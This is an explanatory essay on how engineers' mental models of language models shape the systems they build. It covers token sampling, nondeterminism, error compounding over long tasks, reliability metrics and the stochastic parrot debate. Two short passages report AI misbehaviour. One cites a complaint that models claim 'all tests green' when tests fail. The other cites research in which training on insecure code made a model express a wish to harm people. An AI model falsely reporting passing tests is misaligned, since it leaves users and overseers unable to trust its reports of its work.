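# Pattern matcher or reasoner: how engineers' mental models of language models shape the systems they build

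## How language models produce text, and four ways engineers picture them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Chatbots, coding assistants and a growing amount of office software run on LLMs. Most engineers who build these products pay for access to a model rather than train one. They write instructions for it and build ordinary software around it, relying on some idea of what the model is and how it will behave.

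Engineers and researchers disagree about how to understand language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a polarised field in which some researchers see genuine intelligence in the same systems that others regard as pattern matchers. The dispute matters in practice because an engineer who expects one kind of mistake will build checks for that kind and may leave others unchecked.

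### From prompt to text

The text given to the model is called the context. The network uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | all tokens so far). Given the context "The customer wants a", the model might assign "refund" a probability of 0.4, "replacement" 0.2 and "discount" 0.1, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. The surrounding software then samples, meaning it picks one token at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software pick the most likely tokens more often, and raising it does the opposite.

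Within each round, the network converts every token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can move information from "class" into the numbers for "it".

A chat runs on the same loop. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the software starts with a preamble, hidden from the user, that sets the scene and describes the assistant's part, as in a play script. The software adds the user's words under one speaker's name, and the model continues the script under the other's. The whole script goes back through the network for each new token, so anything said early in a conversation can affect what comes later.

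### Training, reasoning models and agents

The probabilities come from training, which starts with pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Predicting the next token well may take more than word statistics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. It argues that continuing the solution correctly requires understanding the multiplication algorithm. Only experiments on a particular network can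 settle whether it has learned the algorithm or a shortcut that often yields the right digits.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers train it further on example conversations, and then on human ratings of its responses or on automatic rewards, such as a point for code that passes its tests. The model still generates text in the same loop, but its probabilities change, which popular descriptions often miss. They originally estimate what would come next in text from the internet, and after post-training they lean towards whatever the developers rewarded.

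A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens that enter the context and influence the answer. A model that answers immediately has one pass through the network to produce the first token of its answer. If it first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, it has a thousand more passes and can draw on what it wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, lists planning, tool use and the inspection of alternatives among the benefits. An older guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, presented reasoning models and ordinary GPT models as two families that needed different prompts. In OpenAI's current documentation, developers choose a level of reasoning effort with each request.

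An agent is a model in a harness that takes actions in a loop until a task is done. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks, so an engineer who judges the model by an agent's results is also judging the harness. If the model's output contains a request to run a program's tests, the harness runs them and adds the results to the context, and the model's next output can respond to any failures. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads files, runs commands and changes code in this way, with or without a person watching. The context has a maximum size, and Anthropic warns that performance falls as the context fills. For long tasks, Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep progress notes and a record of tests in files outside the context, and to give the agent tools to check its own work.

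### What a mental model is

Psychologists call a person's working idea of such a system a mental model. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them in the world. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls with the tide at a given place, though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik added that any working model is an analogy and is "bound somewhere to break down".

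Philip Johnson-Laird gave the term a more specific meaning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. According to his theory, as introduced in *What are mental models?*, people reason by constructing a model of each possibility that the premises allow, and they make more mistakes when a problem requires more models. These models share structure with the situations they represent. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik required only that a model have the right relation between inputs and outputs.

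Interface designers adopted the looser sense, which is the one that matters here. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman separated the conceptual model of a device, which its designers or teachers devise to be accurate and complete, from the mental model that a user forms by handling it. Norman wrote that the user's model "need not be technically accurate", but it has to work, meaning that the user can run it mentally to predict what the device will do. He watched experienced people use pocket calculators and found their models full of gaps and superstitions. They pressed the CLEAR key several times on machines that didn't need clearing. Norman thought this fairly sensible, since the same habit worked on every calculator and took almost no effort.

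The habit can do more harm with language models. In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer reports a study of 18 people who used a calendar with a voice interface built on an LLM. The system could generally turn a rambling account of someone's day into calendar entries, but some participants still dictated clipped phrases such as "9 am ate breakfast". One assumed a need to "speak like a computer" because of experience with another product's transcripts. The computer science students were the most cautious. The sample was small and Hoefer inferred the participants' mental models from their remarks, so the study is suggestive at most, but it does show how a mental model formed on older software can keep people from using what a newer system offers. Hoefer also notes that nobody, including the designer, has a complete conceptual model of an LLM to pass on to the user, a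 difficulty that Norman's calculators did not pose.

### Four pictures

Four mental models, or pictures, recur in what engineers write about LLMs. All four are compatible with the token loop, but they differ on what the trained network does to produce its probabilities, and therefore on where mistakes will occur.

In the pattern-matcher picture, a model produces text by drawing on similar text in its training data, without reasoning. Brake, who teaches digital electronics, recommends this view in *Mental Models Matter*. By building a processor from logic gates, his students lose the illusion that a single core does several things at once, and he wants LLM users to lose a similar illusion. He borrows Brad DeLong's description of the models as "flexible interpolative functions from prompts to continuations". Interpolation here means prediction for cases that resemble the training examples.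 An engineer who holds this view therefore expects good results on familiar tasks and sudden failure on unfamiliar ones, or on familiar ones in a new wording. That engineer will choose common tasks, put worked examples in the prompt, test with altered inputs and not trust the model's explanations of its answers. Brake concedes that treating an LLM as a person may work, but objects that it distorts the user's understanding of the tool.

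Engineers with a background in conventional software often prefer the function picture, in which the model is a component with typed inputs, typed outputs and an error rate. *From Chatbots to Components*, an article from the software consultancy Atomic Object, urges developers to stop chatting with LLMs and call them as "fuzzy" functions. In this picture, errors are like failures on an unreliable network. They will happen at a measurable rate, which may change when the supplier replaces the model. Developers handle them with familiar methods. They keep prompts under version control, validate every output, retry with a stronger model when validation fails and send doubtful cases to a person, whose corrections become new test cases. However, an error rate measured on last month's inputs holds for next month's only if the inputs stay similar, and the function picture gives engineers no way to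 tell which differences between inputs matter.

In the colleague picture, the model understands a task and works through it as a person would. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* for its current models tells developers to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who does not know the organisation's norms. An earlier version of the advice suggested showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because if the colleague is confused, Claude probably will be too. In this picture, mistakes come mainly from missing context, so the engineer explains the purpose, supplies the background and delegates whole tasks. This is useful even for someone who doubts that the model understands anything, since a vague prompt leaves many continuations plausible. But the picture gives engineers no reason to expect mistakes that no competent employee would make. Marks and colleagues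 list some of these, such as models with advanced mathematical abilities stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

Shanahan and colleagues recommend picturing the model as a role-player that produces what a certain character or author would say. They offer this as a way to use words such as "believes" without taking them literally. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as champions, because it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. An engineer can also use this picture to investigate a false answer by asking the same question many times. If the answers vary widely in meaning, the model is making something up. If they agree on a falsehood, the wrong information is probably in its weights or the model is playing a deceiver. An engineer with this picture writes a prompt that establishes the right character, and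 watches for anything later in the conversation that might change that character.

Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and left open whether it also applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that it does, and that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that training a model to insert security holes into code also made it express a wish to harm people, but the effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. A change of character would explain the difference, because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions. Similarity to training text does not obviously explain it, since the code was the same in both cases. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is,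 and they attribute errors like the one about 9.11 to the limits of the underlying network. They may well be right, but this means the role-player picture is a poor guide to which sums a model will get wrong.

### One email, four designs

Suppose a shop wants software to decide whether a customer's email asks for a refund. One customer writes: "The kettle came with a cracked lid, same as the last one. I don't want a third. Can you sort this out?" The email doesn't contain the word "refund", but most people would conclude that the customer wants the money back. Engineers who picture language models differently would plausibly build different systems to classify such emails.

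| Picture | What the engineer puts in the prompt | What the engineer tests | When a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Labelled emails, several of them without the word "refund" | Reworded and unusual emails | The email looks unlike the examples |
| Function | A fixed question with the permitted answers "yes", "no" and "unclear" | The error rate on a few hundred labelled emails, and again after each change of model | The answer is "unclear" or fails validation |
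| Colleague | The refund policy, the customer's order history and the reason for sorting the emails | A sample of finished cases | The model asks for guidance |
| Role-player | A description of an impartial clerk who records what customers request | Agreement between repeated runs, and emails written to change the clerk's role | The runs disagree |

Some of these measures combine easily, and a careful team might adopt most of them. Shanahan and colleagues advise moving between metaphors, and no single row is enough. Validation, for example, can confirm that an answer has the right form even when content is missing. In Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), a prototype produced well-formed output every time but never filled in all the required sections.

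An engineer's picture of the model affects how much they delegate to it. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the kettle email and adds that the customer has ruled out a replacement. An engineer with the colleague picture takes the remark as the reason for the answer, and after a few weeks of such remarks may let the system issue refunds by itself. An engineer with the pattern-matcher picture takes it as the kind of text that usually follows a "yes", and keeps a person in charge of refunds. The first approach risks paying refunds on emails that only resemble refund requests, while the second risks paying staff to repeat work the software already does well.

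Choosing between them requires answering three questions. What does someone mean by calling a language model a pattern matcher? For which tasks and models is that claim true? Where it is true, what should a builder do differently?

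## What "stochastic" means, and what randomness does and does not show

A process is stochastic if chance affects its outcome. Text generation usually fits this definition because the software draws each token at random, and some people treat this as proof that a language model only matches patterns. Engineers more often say "non-deterministic", and they use the word for four different problems. Suppose the shop's software answers "yes" to the kettle email on Monday and "no" on Tuesday. The random draw may have gone differently, the server may have done its arithmetic in another order (even at temperature zero), or a developer may have reworded the prompt overnight. If the software wrongly answers "no" on both days, people may still blame the model's randomness, even though the answer hasn't varied. Lowering the temperature helps only with problems caused by the random draw.

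### Random sampling

The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The formula has no value at zero itself, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

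A low temperature suits tasks where the developer wants the same answer to the same input, but it doesn't generally make the answer more accurate. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 for the kettle email and "yes", the right answer, 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 is right two times in five, and temperature zero is never right. Temperature zero also hides the variation between answers, which is a useful warning. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, recommends asking a model for any number at least three times, because the spread of the answers shows how far to trust them. He compares this to structural engineering, where designers build in tolerance for what they cannot measure.

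### Different answers at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, but hosted models often give different ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1.

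According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server can give different outputs for the same request because the number of other customers' requests varies. The server processes requests together in batches, and its routines split up their additions differently for batches of different sizes. This can shift a token's score slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but the lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces the same output every time.

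The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". These answers are consistent, since Queens is part of New York City, but every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts diverged further.

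To fix this, the lab rewrote the three operations that sum long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new code is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26, though the lab had put little effort into optimising the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the method.

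A developer who uses a model through a paid API cannot install this fix, but can get repeatable answers by storing each one and reusing it for identical inputs. The problem is worst in reasoning models. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output, and a rounding difference early in a reasoning trace can lead to a different line of reasoning and change the accuracy.

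### Rewording and plain error

A reworded prompt is a new input, so even a deterministic system may respond to it differently, and if it does, the difference will appear on every run. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an example from biology in which models received the same list of borderline genes and two similarly worded requests for a ranked top twenty. For some models, the two rankings had very few genes in common, even where each wording produced a stable ranking on repeated runs. A developer who checks only whether repeated runs of the same prompt agree would miss this.

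The size of the effect varies widely. *AfriSyCo* (2026) finds that assertive phrasing pushes models towards an answer by 42.5 percentage points with one wording, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a test in the Twi language, one paraphrase cut the rate at which the small model Qwen3-8B picked the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rephrasing a forecasting agent's instructions for using tools changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 points. Stability also differs between models. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026), Iftikhar and Rausch collected 540 software diagrams from three older models, using three paraphrases of each task and ten runs of each prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very stable across repeated runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied substantially across both runs and paraphrases.

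No known style of wording fixes this in general. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask models to grade other models' work, and none of six wording features, such as "You are an expert evaluator", consistently raised agreement between models. The practical remedy is to write several paraphrases, test them on labelled examples from the actual task, keep the best, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. Where customers write the text, the developer can only measure how much the wording matters.

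Fowler complains that models report "all tests green" when the tests fail. Reducing randomness would not fix this kind of error, since a model can repeat a false report as consistently as a true one. A verifier would help, which is anything that checks the output, such as a test suite, a rule or a person. Fowler also advises against asking a model for any figure that ordinary code can calculate.

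### Whether randomness rules out reasoning

Randomness and reasoning are independent properties, so an engineer cannot tell whether a system reasons by observing whether its output is random. An insurance assessor who reads the same claim in March and again in June may award different amounts, but she weighed the evidence both times, and few people would deny that she reasoned. A table that lists the product of every pair of whole numbers up to 1,000 always gives the same answer to the same question, yet answering requires only finding the right entry, which takes no reasoning.

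The Feynman experiment supports this. Changing how the server adds numbers reduced the number of different texts from 80 to one without changing the model's weights. The variation was not evidence that the model could not reason, because a new addition routine would not have given it that ability.

A better argument rests on sensitivity to wording, which can occur without any randomness. Someone who works out an answer from the facts of a case should reach the same answer when only the phrasing changes. If a model's answer flips with an irrelevant change of wording, that is some evidence that something other than the facts produced it. Finding out what the model responded to takes careful tests, such as altering a problem to expose a memorised answer.

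### How errors compound over a long task

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. At 0.99 per step, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

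H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a model that is right on 99% of steps can complete about 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% can complete about 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time.

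Experiments have since undermined the assumption of a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but without reasoning traces even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had the same weakness, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

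Reasoning does not make the error rate constant, however. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, a chain of calculations in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. These are small models and an artificial task, but an engineer who predicts accuracy on long jobs by multiplying out the accuracy measured on short ones may well be too optimistic.

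Ord has revised the half-life proposal and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success rates even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

Correcting errors changes the result far more. If a verifier catches nine errors in ten and a retry fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by having several model calls vote on each move. Unlike this puzzle, most office work doesn't divide neatly into tiny steps with one right answer each.

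Agents without such a check seem to be worse at catching mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, though much of its evidence comes from older models. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that many failures come from agents ignoring evidence they already had.

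### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks, so researchers also use two other measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p and independent tries, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average across those tasks.

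Two systems can both succeed 90% of the time on average but have different pass^8 scores. If one succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If the other always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 0.58. Both score above 0.999 on pass@8. The uneven system is also easier to manage, because an engineer who finds out which tasks it sometimes fails can send those to a person. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks this way, into those an agent solves on every run, some runs or no runs.

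Real agents are uneven too. Zhao cites data from the evaluation group METR in which repeated runs of a model on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs.

The right measure depends on how the output is used. A programmer with a good test suite can generate eight versions of a patch and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is the relevant measure. Each of the shop's customers gets the software's first output, so a manager who wants no complaints needs pass^k.

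### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied pass^k to questions that people can typically answer in about a minute. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of one problem that differ in names, order or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if some model had got it wrong at least once during development, and a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They then gave each question to each of 18 models six times, without tools.

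On a single try the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter measure required a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, which makes sixteen correct answers. On that, the same five models averaged 86%. All five had solved every family at least once. These results from Kelly and colleagues show how the gap widens for weaker models:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on all sixteen tries at a family |
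|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries were independent, all sixteen tries at a question would succeed about 70% of the time, but they did so 92.4% of the time. Its score also barely falls between one try and four. Nearly all its failures are therefore on questions it gets wrong every time, so repeating a question would not reveal the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fails far more erratically. Averaged over all the models, roughly half the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always failed, and the rest came from questions it sometimes failed.

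Vision errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its sixteen-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Another 8% of wrong answers came from answering the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. Models from different companies tended to fail the same version of a question. In one question family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so a second model is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than one might expect.

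The 86% does not show that models do worse than people. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether a person could get all sixteen right. The researchers also chose questions that had tripped models up, so the results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but not for the models. An engineer who thinks of the model as a colleague would probably double-check its logic and trust its counting.

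### Reliability of agents

Models have more chances to go wrong when they run as agents, and agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web research and simulated customer service. The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and again with five paraphrases of the instructions.

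The researchers scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never completes the task and 0 if it completes it half the time, so an agent that fails every time still gets a perfect score. Consistency was low even though repeated failure counted toward it, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. The newest models handled paraphrases somewhat better. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the study included only 26 customer-service tasks and used one harness per benchmark.

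Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that handles 90% of refund emails correctly could save the shop's staff a lot of time if they approve each payment. If the payments go out automatically, customers will be the first to find the mistakes in the other 10%.

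## The stochastic parrot description and the argument about meaning

The best-known version of the pattern-matcher picture is the phrase "stochastic parrot". Randomness shows little about whether a system reasons, so the dispute is over the word "parrot", which suggests that a language model repeats and recombines words without understanding them. The case for that view rests on an argument about meaning from 2020, when the leading models were far weaker and engineers used them very differently.

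### Where the phrase came from

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, 2021) is about whether language models can be too big. It deals mostly with the problems of scale, such as the energy that training uses, datasets too large to document, and the prejudices that models pick up from web text. Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that it should have been two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and the other making a claim about meaning that is irrelevant or wrong. This division is useful even to someone who disagrees with Gyges about the claim, because energy use and biased data are problems whether or not a model understands anything.

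In the passage that defines "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". They use "language model" to mean a system that learns by predicting strings of text, including BERT and GPT-3.

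Much of the passage is about why readers see an intention behind fluent output. People understand each other by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, and they can't easily stop doing this when the text comes from software. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" on Facebook. Translation software rendered this as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Fluency can hide an error from readers who never see the original. This point holds up well whether or not the software understands anything.

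In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest a test for whether a system has real communicative intent or merely steers a model's style or topic. The test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Later contributors to the debate have mostly ignored this test.

### The argument from form to meaning

The claim that models lack meaning comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter discussion, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, and won a prize at a leading computational linguistics conference. Bender and Koller place the claim in an older tradition. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. In 1990 Stevan Harnad argued that nobody could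 learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. For "Open the window!", i concerns an actual window.
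2. Training on text supplies only form, meaning the marks, sounds or characters themselves. It supplies the e in each pair without the i.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.

It follows that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

A thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because that only requires coherent text. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to,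 so it sends a reply B often gave to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus can't give any useful advice.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store.

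Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without compilers or sample inputs and outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, but they say this is the point, because the training data lacks what the tasks require. They also cite research finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that infants learned Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings.

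### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Some theories of language reject the first premise. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined a language as everything its users say and write. If he was right, a system that models text models the language itself. Even Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of the AI industry who defends the parrot metaphor, remarks in *On Flocks* that language models do refer to meaning by some definitions in media studies.

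Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They say they chose the most general definition of meaning they could, and that a relation between words and other words would leave out what people use language for. Their definition is reasonable for linguists, but an engineer may need something else. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied understanding that people have. The shop that sorts refund emails needs the functional kind. Bender and Koller's argument matters to the shop only if the model's lack of a link to the world leads to wrong answers, as it does in the octopus story.

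### Do today's models learn only from form?

Bender and Koller explicitly limit the second premise to models that train without further data about meaning, and they welcome research that pairs text with photographs or records of successful conversations. Most current products fall outside their argument, because many models train on captioned images and post-training adds information about what readers wanted and whether code worked.

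This doesn't show that the extra data is enough. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* all accepted images as input, yet most of their errors were in vision. A model trained on words paired with images can learn what "left of the mug" refers to, but it may still learn it badly.

Even plain text is less purely form than the premise suggests. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that this is partial grounding, but reply that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. This reply seems weak, because a unit test is also text, and a network reduces its training error by predicting the expected value correctly, even if its developers did nothing to help it recognise unit tests.

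The effect of tools is more contentious. In a close reading of the defining passage, Salvaggio (2026) grants that a model becomes more useful if it can look up whether a train has left the station, but says this changes little about meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. A passenger who checks the timetable on a phone also receives it as text, although the passenger has direct experience of stations too. Salvaggio is more doubtful of the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because the industry uses human feedback to fit its text to an imagined reader.

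The lookup matters a great deal in practice. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicted tokens in the same way, but its answers now depended on records outside it.

### How much of the world can text reveal?

The third premise is the most interesting, because it could fail even for a model that sees nothing but text. Suppose a large collection of letters mentions how far apart various towns are. With enough of these distances, someone who has never seen the country could draw a map with the right shape, though it might be a mirror image and they couldn't tell which way is north. Text can thus show how things relate to one another without showing which things they are. The octopus might likewise learn that coconuts are hard, fall from palms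 and suit a catapult, and still be unable to pick one out on a beach.

Relations of this kind are often enough for a system that answers in text. The octopus fails partly because it has heard only two people chatting, whereas a modern model is also trained on survival manuals. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that an octopus that hasn't learned meaning can only memorise replies. An octopus that had worked out the map could answer questions about routes that nobody had mentioned. Finding out whether real networks build such maps requires experiments on their internal workings.

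Behavioural evidence can at least rule out the crudest alternative, that surface statistics such as which words tend to occur together can explain everything a model does. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages to five models without giving example sentences, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. The rules called for text unlike anything in ordinary writing. A search of eight large training datasets for 19 characteristic phrases from the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts.

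One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Others presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely echoed their prompts, both kinds of prompt should have produced many rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the English stories and 57% in the invented language. For OLMo, an open model, the figures were 0.6% and 71%. In a second experiment, models had to add an extra verb after each verb, and they chose less closely related verbs when told the two should be unrelated. In a third, some models produced translations into an invented language that exactly matched the answer key.

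These results count strongly against explanations based on surface statistics alone. They count less against Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a link to something outside language, because a system could follow rules about letters and verbs without that link. Four of the five configurations also used post-trained models, which the 2020 argument doesn't cover. The fifth used a base version of Llama and gave the weakest evidence. Its invented-language stories did not reliably contain more rare pairs than the English stories it wrote when the prompt included the pairs. That may only show that base models are bad at following instructions.

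### "Three plus five equals"

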